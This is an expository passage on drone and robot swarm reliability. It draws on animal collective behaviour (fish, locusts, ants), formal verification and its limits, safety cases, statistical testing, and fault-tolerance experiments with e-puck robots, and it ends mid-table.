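Copying can also spread a mistake through a group in which everyone reasons well. *Agenda Setting and The Emperor’s New Clothes* illustrates this with people choosing between two burger restaurants. Alice's own evidence favours one, but she has seen Bob and Carol go to the other. If she assumes that each of them acted on evidence as good as hers, the evidence is two to one against her, so she follows them. The next customer sees three people at the same restaurant, although Alice's choice added no new evidence. This process is called an information cascade, and Giraldeau and colleagues applied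 the argument to animals in 2002. A fish or bird can usually see what its neighbours do but not what they saw, so it cannot tell three independent sightings from one sighting and two copies.

Suppose drones decide one after another whether a bridge is intact. Each has a camera that is right 70 percent of the time, and each broadcasts only its conclusion. A drone follows its own camera if the evidence is otherwise tied. If the first two drones agree, all the later ones do best to go along with them, whatever their own cameras show. If the first two disagree, their conclusions cancel out, and the next two are in the same position as the first two were. Both drones in a pair are wrong 9 percent of the time and both are right 49 percent of the time, so the swarm ends up wrong in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16 percent.

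Adding more drones does not lower this figure. But if 101 drones shared their camera readings and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times, provided the cameras erred independently. That is a strong assumption, because a shadow that causes an error in one camera may well cause the same error in a hundred identical ones.

Herbert-Read, Buhl and colleagues (2015), in *Initiation and spread of escape waves within animal groups*, startled schools of fish with a simulated attack and found that the small percentage of fish that detected the danger started an escape wave through the rest of the school by changing speed and direction. It is hard to be sure that the other fish were copying them, since they might have seen the threat a moment later. *Flash Expansion Threshold in Whirligig Swarms* describes an experiment that avoids this problem, using whirligig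 beetles, which swim on the surface of ponds. The experimenters mixed sighted and unsighted beetles and showed the group an imitation predator overhead, so any unsighted beetle that responded must have been responding to the other beetles.

In 2015, Rosenthal and colleagues mapped which fish startle which others in schools of golden shiners, a small freshwater species. An alarm crosses a school much faster than the fish change places, so the researchers could treat the links between fish as fixed while it spread. The links differed in strength and direction, so one fish may easily startle another but not be easily startled by it. The review *On the integration of collective motion and temporal synchrony in animal collectives* reports that fish at the front and sides of the school were the most influential and the most easily influenced, because they had relatively few neighbours but strong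 links to them.

Rosenthal and colleagues used a model that *Transition from simple to complex contagion in collective decision-making* describes as a fractional threshold, in which a fish startles when a large enough share of its neighbours have startled. If the share is one third, a fish at the edge with three neighbours responds to a single alarm, while a fish in the middle with twelve needs four. A false alarm is therefore more likely to spread from the edge than from the crowded middle, where it tends to die out.

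Rosenthal and colleagues could use their map to predict, at the first startle, whether a large cascade was likely. This is good evidence that group behaviour can be forecast even when single animals behave erratically, but the forecast requires knowing where each fish is and what it can see. An operator out of contact with a swarm has no such map. A designer can still simulate false alarms at different positions before launch and adjust the threshold, though raising it to stop more false alarms also stops some real ones.

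### Locusts and the missing alignment rule

Young desert locusts, which cannot yet fly, march across the ground in huge bands. For years they were a leading example of animals behaving as the Vicsek model predicts. Buhl, Sumpter and colleagues (2006), in *From disorder to order in marching locusts*, put different numbers of them in a ring-shaped arena and reported a rapid change from disordered to aligned marching as density increased. This looked like the phase transition in the model.

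Buhl and colleagues also saw groups that had been marching steadily in one direction suddenly turn round, although nothing outside the group had changed. These reversals occurred at densities typical of locusts in the field. Fish also change pattern without an outside cause. *Collective States, Multistability and Transitional Behavior in Schooling Fish* describes groups of 30 to 300 golden shiners in which some shifts between patterns followed contact with the tank wall and others began with individual fish away from it. Even with complete knowledge of such a group's surroundings, you could not predict when it would next change.

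Crowded locusts also tend to be well aligned, so the 2006 experiment left unclear whether an insect joins a march because it sees more neighbours or because those neighbours agree more about direction. This problem is hard to avoid with real animals. In 2025 Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues, in *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*, used virtual reality to separate the two effects. They surrounded a freely walking locust with a projected band of moving insects and varied the band's density and alignment independently, from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre and from random headings to perfect agreement. In 421 trials, the real locust's tendency to march with the band depended strongly on the band's alignment but not significantly on its density, and a few virtual locusts were enough to draw it along if they all walked the same way. When Sayin and colleagues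 reanalysed the 2006 data and allowed for the effects of group size, they found no density threshold there either.

In earlier fieldwork during Kenya's 2020 locust outbreak, the researchers tested which sense locusts use to coordinate their marching. They clipped the antennae of some locusts, painted over the eyes of others, and put them back into marching bands. Locusts that could not smell still marched with the band, but blinded ones moved in random directions even in dense crowds, so the insects evidently coordinate by sight.

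Each locust might still have looked at its neighbours' headings and copied them, as the standard models assume. In the most telling test, a locust stood midway between two virtual bands marching side by side in the same direction. If locusts copy their neighbours' headings, it should have marched forward in the gap, because the attractions to left and right would cancel out. Most instead turned sideways and headed for one of the bands. Each virtual insect vanished after a tenth of a second, so the real locust could not simply have fixed on one of them.

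The reflex that makes many animals turn with a moving background also does not seem enough to explain why locusts march together. Locusts reared alone had this reflex at least as strongly as locusts reared in crowds, but only the crowd-reared ones marched with a virtual band.

Sayin and colleagues propose that a locust keeps track of the directions in which it sees its neighbours and that these directions compete in its brain until one wins. The locust heads between two neighbours if they are close together, but picks one if they are far enough apart. Eleven real locusts following pairs of virtual ones switched from averaging to choosing in this way. In simulations, many such insects end up marching in the same direction because they follow one another, although none of them has a rule about alignment.

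Several experiments could have supported explicit alignment but did not, which is strong evidence against it. The proposed mechanism has less direct support, because nobody has yet found the nerve circuits that locusts use to pursue their neighbours. Iain Couzin, the senior author, had worked on the 2006 experiment and on one of the models that the new results contradict. He told the Max Planck Society, in *Rewriting the rules of locust swarms*, that inferring how animals in moving groups interact is "notoriously difficult", because they all influence one another at the same time.

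Several rules can produce the same pattern, so a model that matches a group's behaviour well does not show which rule the group follows. Circular mills are another example, because ants form them by following scent, while simulated fish form them without scent. This does not refute the mathematics of the Vicsek model, and drones programmed to align would still follow it as far as its assumptions hold.

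The difference between rules matters when conditions change. Two drone swarms could fly north in equally neat columns, one because its drones copy their neighbours' headings and the other because each drone pursues the one in front. An observer could watch both for an hour and see no difference. But if a straggler from each swarm were placed between two northbound columns, the drone that copies headings would carry on north, while the drone that pursues would turn east or west, perhaps into the path of the column it was trying to join. A forecast based only on the earlier flight would be wrong for one of them.

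### How far the analogy holds

Biologists needed almost two decades and a virtual-reality laboratory to cast serious doubt on the idea that locusts follow a rule of aligning with their neighbours. A programmer can check whether a drone has such a rule by reading its code. This is harder if the drone's behaviour comes from a trained neural network, and an enemy or an arms inspector may not have the code at all.

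The rules that animals follow in groups have been tested far more thoroughly than those of any drone program. Animals have lived by them through countless generations of weather and predators, and lineages whose rules failed too often died out.

Still, natural selection does not reliably eliminate rare failures. Brady and colleagues estimate that the army ants' subfamily is about 87 million years old, and army ants still sometimes march in circles. A colony may have a million workers, so losing a few hundred matters little to it, whereas a hundred drones could be the whole swarm. Selection also favours rules that help animals leave descendants, which does not show whether those rules would make drones search a valley properly or spare a village.

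The same feedback loops can arise in any swarm whose members respond to traces or movements they produce themselves. Drones that mark their route with a virtual pheromone and prefer strongly marked routes could end up circling as ants do, and so could drones that each follow the one in front. Unlike ants, drones can be programmed to break out of the circle. Each could add up its own turns with a gyroscope and leave the formation after, say, three full circles in the same direction, without needing a satellite signal or an operator. This remedy also needs testing, because drones that all leave at once may scatter.

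Drones that pass on conclusions can copy one another's errors, as animals do, and they may be more vulnerable to this than animals are. Fish differ in eyesight, hunger and boldness, so something that startles one may not startle the next. Drones from one production line share the same sensors and software, so they may all make the same mistake independently before any of them copies another. Unlike fish, though, drones can attach the sensor reading and an identification number to each message, so that the others can count each observation only once.

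Drone swarms can also have thresholds, because any rule that depends on how many neighbours respond can produce abrupt changes. But a density measured in locusts per square metre cannot be used to predict the spacing at which drones will align, and the 2025 reanalysis casts doubt on whether there was a density threshold even for locusts. Some of what drives the animals also has no counterpart in drones. Marching locusts keep moving partly to avoid being eaten by the locusts behind them, so copying only their steering would leave out part of what makes the band march.

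## What formal verification and simulation can establish about a swarm

Engineers who know the rules each drone follows can use a computer to work out their consequences. Each run of a simulation shows what happens from one starting position with one set of random events. Formal verification aims to cover every possible run by proving statements about a mathematical model of the swarm. In model checking, one form of formal verification, a program searches every state the model can reach. If a run breaks a stated requirement, the program prints it step by step so that engineers can see what went wrong.

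### Three obedient robots and a broken swarm

Researchers have tried these methods repeatedly on the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a group of wireless robots together. Each robot follows four rules.

1. Drive straight ahead, steering around anything in the way.
2. Regularly broadcast "Are you there?" and count the replies, which come only from robots within radio range.
3. If the count falls below a threshold, called α, assume that you are leaving the swarm and turn back through 180 degrees.
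4. When the count recovers, turn in a random direction, so that the swarm does not collapse in on itself.

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, used a model checker to test whether these rules work. They placed robots on a square grid whose opposite edges join, gave each a radio range of one square in every direction, and set α to 1. They then checked whether a robot that loses contact always regains it eventually. With two robots moving in step, this held in every possible run on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, but with three robots it failed on every grid they tried.

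In one failing run, robots A and B drive north, one behind the other, while C starts beside A and drives south. After one step, C is two squares from A and out of range. C turns round and follows, but it never catches up because all the robots move at the same speed. A and B never turn back because each still has the other as a neighbour, which is enough when α is 1.

All three robots have followed their rules, and each would pass an individual test of whether it counts replies correctly and turns when it should. The swarm still breaks up, because a robot with one neighbour cannot detect that another robot is missing.

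Doubling the radio range did not fix the problem. Neither did raising α to 2, which could leave all three robots driving in the same direction, each trying to reach a second neighbour that stayed out of range. Dixon and colleagues attribute the failures to a flaw in the algorithm that lets a robot or cluster break away when only a single link joins it to the rest of the swarm. Nembrini, who designed the algorithm, had already described this flaw and dealt with it in a later version. That the model checker found it again is good evidence that the model captured something real, but doesn't show how well the method finds unknown faults. Dixon and colleagues also reproduced these kinds of run in an ordinary simulation.

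A swarm can meet this requirement and still break apart. With α set to 1, four robots could split into two pairs that drive apart for ever, and the swarm would still pass model checking because every robot would have a neighbour. In her 2015 workshop slides, *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, Dixon acknowledges that the property "isn't exactly what we need". A proof will rule out fragmentation only if whoever writes the requirement anticipates it.

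### How the states multiply

The researchers stopped at three robots because of state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of combined states as robots are added. If one robot has 100 possible states, two robots have 100 × 100, or 10,000, combined states. Three have a million and ten have $10^{20}$. A computer that examined a billion states a second would need more than 3,000 years to check all the states for ten robots.

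On the 5 × 5 grid, each robot can be in any of 25 squares, face in any of four directions, and be in one of two modes (driving normally or trying to rejoin). That makes 200 states for one robot, 40,000 for two and 8 million for three. Other researchers' simulations of the alpha algorithm typically used 40 robots, which would have about $10^{92}$ states on this grid. Model checkers can store large sets of similar states in compressed form, so the number of states does not strictly limit what they can check. Checking times still rose sharply, as most of the two-robot checks finished within two minutes, while some of the three-robot checks took several hours.

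Many of these states are equivalent, because a formation heading north behaves exactly like the same formation rotated to head east. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours of Swarm Navigation Algorithms* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2019) uses this symmetry by recording the robots' positions relative to one of them instead of their positions on the grid. For three robots on an 8 × 8 grid, this cut one version of the model from 134 million states to 1.1 million. The time for one check on a 6 × 6 grid fell from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes, and the largest grid that could be checked with three robots grew from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16.

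A full check of four robots still took too long, although the researchers found a failing run by restricting where the robots could start. Symmetry helped so little here because it divided the number of states on the 8 × 8 grid by about 128, while each extra robot multiplies that number by 512.

Dixon and colleagues proved that, when robots move in step, a failing run like the one with A, B and C can be repeated on any larger grid. They have no matching theorem for success, so a success on a small grid may not carry over to a larger one.

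### Which clock the model uses

The two-robot result held only when both robots moved at the same time. When they took turns or moved at different speeds, the model checker found runs in which even two robots permanently lost contact, partly because a robot that had just lost contact might have to wait while the other kept moving.

Dixon and colleagues chose a model in which the robots move simultaneously, since the real robots travel at nearly the same speed and check for neighbours several times per step. They had expected a model with unequal speeds to be the most realistic, because real robots have no common clock, but their version let one robot take hundreds of steps while the other stood still. Antuña and colleagues rejected simultaneous movement because it lets two robots swap squares, which would require real robots to drive through each other.

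They also wrote a new model of the alpha algorithm with its own collision-avoidance rules. In this model, two robots taking turns on a 5 × 5 grid always regained contact, whereas in the earlier one they might not. They concluded that the difference had to be investigated to find out whether either model was wrong. The two teams got opposite answers about an algorithm with four short rules, even though both had used computers to search their models exhaustively. Drones in gusty wind are even harder to model than robots on a floor.

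### Counting robots instead of tracking them

One way to avoid state explosion is to record only how many robots are in each state, not which ones. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2010) models robots that forage for food. Each robot is searching, grabbing food, depositing it, returning home without any, or resting. Leaving aside how long each robot has been in its state, a hundred robots can be spread over these five states in about $10^{70}$ ways. Counting the robots in each state reduces this to 4.6 million possibilities.

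This let the researchers check swarms of 100 to 500 robots. In one scenario, where food gradually became scarcer, they verified that the swarm's energy reserve never dropped more than 5 percent below its starting level during the period they modelled. Such a bound could help an operator who has lost contact and doesn't know what any single robot is doing.

However, the model does not include the robots' positions, so it cannot show whether two robots collide or whether one gets lost. It would therefore not reveal the flaw in the alpha algorithm. Konur and colleagues also left out the time robots spend avoiding one another.

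The model also leaves out chance differences between robots. Suppose 20 robots are searching and each has a 10 percent chance of finding food in the next step. The model moves exactly two, the average number, on to grabbing, even though there is a 12 percent chance that none finds food. These differences matter less in a large swarm, but safety checks often concern unusual runs.

The researchers calculated a probability of 0.59 that a swarm's energy would stay at or above its initial level after the first 2,000 seconds. This figure covers swarms of every size from 100 to 500 and every chance of finding food from 0 to 1, so it does not give the risk for a swarm whose size and chance of finding food are known.

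### Proofs for any number of robots

Counting still requires a known number of robots, and an operator who has lost contact may not know how many are still flying. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, tried to cover swarms of every size in one check. For a requirement about a single robot, they model that robot exactly and merge all the others into one imaginary robot, which records only which states at least one of them occupies. The model stays the same size however many other robots it represents.

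If the requirement holds in this merged model, it holds for every swarm size. A failure is inconclusive, because the merged model also allows some runs that no actual swarm could produce. The program then looks for a cutoff, a swarm size beyond which adding robots never changes whether the requirement holds.

For the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, the program found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes. Three robots can fail to stay connected, so every larger swarm can too. When Kouvaros and Lomuscio instead checked swarm sizes one by one, the program finished with five robots but ran out of time with seven.

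"Fail" here means that a robot could permanently lose contact in at least one possible run, however unlikely. In the three-robot example, two go east together and the third goes west. If 40 robots each choose one of four directions at random, the chance that 39 choose the same one and the last chooses its opposite is less than one in $10^{21}$. There may be much more likely ways to lose a robot, but the proof does not calculate probabilities. A swarm could fail this check and still be reliable enough for many missions.

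The search for a cutoff may never end, because some swarms don't have one. A better program can't entirely remove this problem. As Kouvaros and Lomuscio note, Apt and Kozen showed in 1986 that checking a requirement for every number of components is undecidable in general, meaning no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. Roughly, ever larger groups of simple machines can imitate a computer with ever more memory. A procedure that always worked could therefore determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved no procedure can do.

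Narrower methods can still work where the general verification problem is undecidable. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) explains that many such problems become decidable when the members are indistinguishable and have finitely many states, because the number of members in each state then describes the whole group. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), Kouvaros and Lomuscio defined a restricted class of systems with a reliable procedure for identifying cutoffs, although some systems in that class may have no cutoff.

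Whether a swarm's behaviour can be verified also depends on timing. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) studied robots that move between the points of a ring of any size. No general procedure can determine whether such robots could ever reach a forbidden arrangement if each acts at its own pace, but one exists if they all act in step, and for one class of algorithms even without a common pace. Giving drones a shared rhythm may therefore make their behaviour easier to verify, provided that they can keep to it after losing contact.

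A person can also find a proof for one particular design and have a computer check every step. Balabonski, Courtieu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms* for drones that relay messages between a moving rescue team and its base. They developed the drones' rules and the proof together. They proved that an unbroken chain of drones always links the team to the base and that no two drones ever occupy the same place. The proof holds for any number of drones moving in a continuous plane instead of on a grid.

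This is close to the guarantee that the alpha algorithm lacks, but it holds only under strong conditions. All the drones must act in step and complete every move, none may misbehave, and there must be enough of them to form the chain. If a gust stops one drone from reaching its next position in time, the theorem no longer applies to the real swarm.

### Uncertain starts and trained controllers

Models that use grids or short lists of modes leave out most of the physics. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) studies robots with continuously running clocks. Each robot flashes a light when its clock reaches the end of a cycle, and the others then move their clocks forward. After enough flashes, all the robots flash together, even though synchrony isn't written into any rule.

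Given the exact starting value of every clock, the program verified that 280 robots synchronise in just under four minutes. When each starting value could vary within a range 1 percent of a cycle wide, the program still succeeded with two robots, but with three it did not finish within the one-minute limit. Small uncertainties add up until more than one robot could flash first, and the program then has to follow every possible order.

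More computing time might well allow larger swarms, since a minute is short. But the drop from 280 robots to two shows how much harder verification becomes when the starting state is slightly uncertain, and an engineer planning a real mission never knows that state exactly.

Trained controllers are harder to verify. The robots in all these studies follow short rules that people wrote, but a neural network that turns sensor readings into steering commands has no comparable list of modes to search. With ten sensors that each distinguish 100 levels, a single drone has $10^{20}$ possible inputs, so the number of cases explodes even for one drone.

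Designers can still keep such drones inside a box like the one used for Perdix by putting a short handwritten rule between the network and the motors and verifying only that rule. But the rule does not determine how the drones behave towards one another inside the box, including whether they split up or all choose the same target.

### A safety case for a cloakroom

A proof or a simulation is only useful for safety if someone has said what the group must not do. International standards for service and industrial robots deal with each robot separately, so robots that all meet them could still block a doorway together. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process for dealing with such hazards. It has six stages:

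1. Define the scope of the safety case.
2. Write safety requirements for the swarm.
3. Decide what data and tests are needed.
4. Design the robots' rules.
5. Verify the resulting group behaviour.
6. Deploy the swarm and test it again.

One example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats in a public cloakroom. One requirement is that fewer than 10 percent of the robots are standing still outside the delivery area at any time. Another is that serious collisions increase by less than 0.1 percent over a day when a tenth of the robots lose all communication. Engineers can measure both, but not by looking at a single robot.

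But some of the safeguards assume outside control. A trained person monitors between 5 and 20 robots, and testers must be able to shut down the entire swarm in an emergency. A swarm that has lost contact has neither protection, so its safety case would have to rely on the remaining requirements. AERoS also lacks a complete worked example and doesn't cover robots that learn. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest adding a separate process designed for machine learning to cover them.

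A later study of the cloakroom, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024), compared several kinds of evidence. Five robots had to find three carriers (platforms that hold items) in a room 3.7 metres square and take them to a delivery area. No robot could enter a zone in front of the fire exit, and only one at a time could be in the buffer around that zone. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a simulator with realistic physics and 5 with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built formal models from the simulation data and checked them with a model checker.

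| Source of evidence | Share of time with a robot in the forbidden zone |
|---|---|
| Formal model built from the simple simulation | 7 percent |
| Physics simulation | 23 percent |
| Real robots | 37 percent |

All the methods showed the robots breaking the fire-exit rule, but they gave different frequencies. The difference was even larger for the buffer, where two or more robots were present for an average of 11 seconds in the physics simulation and 44 seconds in the real room. The physics simulator ran the same control code as the real robots, so the code alone cannot explain the difference. Some of it may be chance, because there were few trials, and the cameras sometimes failed to track the real robots. Researchers usually measure this difference between simulation and reality, called the reality gap, by running trials with real robots.

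The agreement is not very impressive, because almost any method would have shown robots entering the forbidden zone. The zone took up more than a tenth of the floor, and the robots wandered at random. The researchers suggest teaching them to avoid the exit only as a future improvement. A swarm that broke the rule once in a thousand runs would have been a much harder test.

The researchers built the formal models from averages of the simulation trials, so even an exhaustive search of the models could not reveal a rare run that the simulations had missed.

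The comparison still helped find faults in the design. In the simple simulation, robots were more often avoiding collisions than working, which could leave them avoiding one another indefinitely. The verification engineers also noticed that the simulation had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one. The only evidence on the requirement that fewer than 10 percent of robots stand still came from the simple simulation, where the robots did not meet it. In a swarm of five, that requirement is met only if no robot stands still.

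### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a swarm fails in a fraction $p$ of its missions. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a swarm's chance of failing a trial, $p$, is 1 percent, its chance of completing 300 trials without a failure is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9 percent. At 95 percent confidence, 300 trials without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 percent, but not lower ones.

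| Independent trials, all without failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent |

With more than a few dozen trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same result. If the real cloakroom robots had kept clear of the fire exit in all five trials, they might still have entered it in almost half of future runs.

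The trials must also be independent. A flight of 300 drones counts as one trial of the swarm, since the drones share the same weather and respond to one another. Three hundred flights over the same field on calm afternoons are separate trials, but they can limit the failure rate only for those conditions, and not for smoke, for example. An enemy has good reason to look for conditions that the testers left out, and automated searches can look for them too. A lawyer reviewing a swarm weapon would therefore need to know the test conditions as well as the number of tests.

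Simulation makes it practical to run 30,000 trials, but those trials measure how often the simulated swarm fails, which may differ from how often the real one does. In the cloakroom, running the physics simulator thousands more times would have given a very precise figure for how long robots crowded the buffer, but that figure could still have been about a quarter of the real time.

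## Laboratory and outdoor experiments with real robot swarms

Engineers need real robots to find out what a simulator gets wrong. Most swarm experiments take place on a laboratory floor with small, cheap machines such as the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot 7 centimetres across with a ring of infrared sensors. Experimenters can disable one robot, keep everything else the same and repeat the run ten times, which gives much better evidence about causes than observing flocks of starlings.

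Much of this work tests whether swarms tolerate faults by default, and whether larger swarms tolerate them better. Researchers long assumed both without examining them, reasoning that no robot in a swarm is essential and any robot can replace any other.

### A broken robot that holds back the rest

In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) checked the assumption fault by fault. Their robots used an algorithm related to the alpha algorithm to stay together by radio contact. They had to move to a beacon and surround it, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. Winfield and Nembrini listed six possible robot faults and worked out how each would affect five group behaviours. Of the thirty combinations, fifteen had no effect on the swarm and nine had a minor effect. In the six serious cases, a robot could no longer travel but stayed in contact with the others.

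A robot that fails completely does little harm, because it stops answering radio calls and the others drive around it like any other obstacle. A robot whose motors stop while its radio still works does much more harm. Its neighbours still count it as a member of the swarm and turn back when they are about to lose contact with it, so it can slow or stop the whole group.

This ranking is based only on how each fault affects the swarm's own task. Winfield and Nembrini class a robot that loses its radio and wanders off at random as a minor problem because the rest of the swarm carries on without it. If the robot were an armed drone, people living under its flight path would probably consider this the more serious of the two faults.

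Winfield and Nembrini did most of this analysis on paper, and still concluded that swarms deserve their reputation for robustness. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, then made real robots fail. Ten e-pucks had to travel as a group towards an infrared beacon, following three rules:

1. Move away from any robot that is too close.
2. After 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anyone, turn towards the estimated centre of the robots nearby.
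3. While the beacon's light falls on you, keep a slightly larger distance from the others.

The beacon sensor detects only light or shade, not where the beacon is. But the robots at the front block the light from reaching those behind. The lit robots keep a larger distance from other robots, which shifts them forward, and the shaded ones follow because of the second rule. The group moves towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. This is emergent behaviour in a strict sense, since it takes at least five robots, and a group of two or three with the same program doesn't move towards the beacon at all.

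Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the swarm took to get clear of its failed members, with ten runs for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot fails completely | 387 seconds |
| Two robots fail completely | 453 seconds |
| One robot loses only its motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots lose only their motors | 1,279 seconds, in the six runs that succeeded |

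The trials confirmed the earlier analysis. In the four unsuccessful runs, two robots with failed motors stopped the swarm from reaching the beacon. In the successful runs, as many as three working robots stayed behind with the two that had failed. The kind of harm could therefore be predicted from the rules, but its extent was much harder to predict. With one motor failure, the standard deviation was 417 seconds, nearly half the average delay.

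The result doesn't apply directly to aircraft, because a quadcopter whose motors stop falls out of the swarm. The nearest equivalent would be a damaged drone that can hover but barely move forward, and keeps broadcasting its position to neighbours programmed to stay near it.

### Why more robots made the swarm less reliable

Engineers often describe a system with spare parts by the number of parts it needs. If a swarm of $N$ robots needs at least $k$ in working order, the chance that it still works after time $t$ is

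$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, q^{\,i}\,(1-q)^{N-i}, \qquad q = e^{-t/T}$$

Here $q$ is the chance that a single robot is still working, and $T$ is the average time before a robot fails. Bjerknes and Winfield had no failure records for e-pucks, so they set $T$ to eight hours, based on a two-year study of 13 other robots. With ten robots, of which five must work, reliability falls quickly after about 100 minutes, by which time the swarm would have travelled only 12 metres.

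Adding spare robots does not always help, because having five working robots is not always enough. The swarm also has to get away from its broken members before too many others fail. The width of a swarm of $N$ robots is proportional to $\sqrt{N}$, so a larger swarm has farther to go, and it is slower by the same factor. The time it needs is therefore proportional to $N$. The measured time for ten robots was 879 seconds, or about 88 seconds per robot. Based on the trials, Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a swarm can cope with motor failures in up to a tenth of its members.

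Doubling the swarm then doubles the number of robots that might fail and also doubles the time in which they might do so. The expected number of failures roughly quadruples, while the number the swarm can tolerate only doubles. The two are equal at about 33 robots. Their formula gives these figures:

| Robots | Time to get clear | Failures expected in that time | Failures tolerated | Chance of staying within the limit |
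|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97 percent |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89 percent |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51 percent |
| 100 | 147 minutes | 26 | 10 | below 0.1 percent |

Making each robot more reliable helps more than adding robots. If the average time before a robot fails rises from 8 hours to 24, the largest swarm with 90 percent reliability grows from about 20 robots to about 70.

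Only the first row is based on trials. The other rows rest on the assumptions that swarms of a hundred keep the same round shape and tolerate the same share of failures as swarms of ten, and that every failure is of the worst kind. The table therefore doesn't show that forty drones are too many. The general argument is stronger than the numbers, because it applies to any swarm in which, as size increases, faults build up faster than the group can shed them. Bjerknes and Winfield also point out that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that swarms are always robust.

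Winfield and Nembrini had found a hint of this in 2005. They assumed that each robot had a 10 percent chance of failing completely and a 0.1 percent chance of becoming an anchor, and that a single anchor would stop the swarm. Under these assumptions, the swarm was most reliable with about three robots. Each extra robot hardly reduced the risk that all would fail, but added another possible anchor. Their calculation was too pessimistic, since ten robots always escaped from one anchor in the later trials.

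### Robots that check one another

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that swarms need something like an immune system, in which healthy robots detect faulty ones and respond. A robot can't always report its own fault, for example if the fault is in its radio. In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (2016), Millard therefore had the robots check their neighbours by simulating them.

Every five seconds, each robot runs a neighbour's program forward from where it recorded the neighbour five seconds earlier. It does this 30 times with different random errors, which gives 30 positions a healthy robot might have reached. If the neighbour is outside the region around those positions, the robot classes the neighbour as faulty. The method needs only the program the neighbour should be running, not a list of possible faults. In a swarm of identical robots, that program is the same as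 the observer's own.

Millard introduced seven faults into a simulated swarm of ten e-pucks, one at a time, with 100 runs for each:

| Fault | Checks of the faulty robot that detected it (median) |
|---|---|
| Both motors dead | 99 percent |
| One motor at half speed | 99 percent |
| Corrupted status messages | 97 percent |
| Motors that cut out for two seconds at a time | 95 percent |
| Control program that switches behaviour at random | 93 percent |
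| Sensor for neighbours dead | 80 percent |
| Same sensor blind towards the front | 56 percent |

The anchoring fault does the most harm but is among the easiest to detect, because it is easy to notice when a robot that should have moved hasn't. Detection also stayed at 90 percent or better when six of the ten robots were faulty. Methods that look for robots behaving differently from the majority would struggle in that case, since the majority is faulty.

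The method's weak point is false alarms. A robot checks about three neighbours in each five-second cycle, so if even 5 percent of checks on healthy robots went wrong, it would wrongly flag a neighbour as faulty about every 30 seconds. Once position measurements had a typical error of 5 millimetres, the method raised too many false alarms to be useful. Ordinary satellite navigation is off by metres, so drones would need a more accurate way to measure one another's positions. Millard's robots also made their predictions with the same simulator that produced the "real" behaviour, which gave them an unrealistic advantage. On physical robots, predicted and real behaviour would diverge even without a fault.

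The e-puck trials suggest that a partly failed robot can endanger the swarm, and that shutting it down once it has been found makes it harmless. However, O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, found that robots that have shut down can become obstacles. He simulated 5, 10 or 20 wheeled robots collecting items in an arena 10 metres square while their motors and sensors gradually wore out. Working robots spent longer near the dead ones while steering around them, and so were more likely to fail there too, which made the obstacle bigger. When the route led through corridors two metres wide, dead robots could block it completely.

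O'Keeffe's alternative is to send a robot back to base for maintenance while it can still make the journey. In ten of eleven comparisons using a realistic fault detector, the swarm collected between 64 and 950 percent more this way than when robots were shut down. These figures overstate the advantage, because the detector raised the alarm earlier than is best for a policy of shutting down. Compared with shutdown at the best possible moment, returning to base performed between 16 percent worse and 50 percent better in the same ten cases. It still has the benefit of saving the robots, but it requires somebody at the base who can repair or replace them.

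The exception was a swarm of five robots without global positioning, which navigated by keeping a chain of contacts back to the base. Even with no faults, each robot collected a median of only 2 items, because the robots stretched the chain to its limit and got stuck. In a swarm of ten, each collected 10. A prediction based only on tests of the smaller swarm would have been far too low for the larger one.

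### Controllers that worked only in simulation

In all these experiments, people wrote the rules. Engineers can also have a computer search for rules that make a simulated swarm do well at a task, and then copy those rules to real robots. This way, they don't have to work out what each robot should do to produce a given group behaviour, but the rules may work less well on real robots than in simulation, a problem called the reality gap.

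Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, compared four ways of designing a controller for 20 e-pucks:

- EvoStick evolves a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into wheel speeds.
- AutoMoDe-Vanilla assembles a controller from twelve ready-made modules, such as "stop", "move towards the light" and "the floor is black".
- A human expert writes any program he likes.
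- A human expert may only combine the same twelve modules.

The computer methods could run 200,000 simulations per task. The experts had four hours and could test their work in the simulator but not on the robots. Other experts had invented the tasks, so nobody could choose tasks that suited a favourite method. Each controller then had ten two-minute runs on real robots and ten in simulation.

| Task | How the swarm scored | Result on the real robots |
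|---|---|---|
| Gather in a shelter with one open side | Robots inside, added up over the run | Both module-based designs did best; the evolved network lost most of its simulated advantage |
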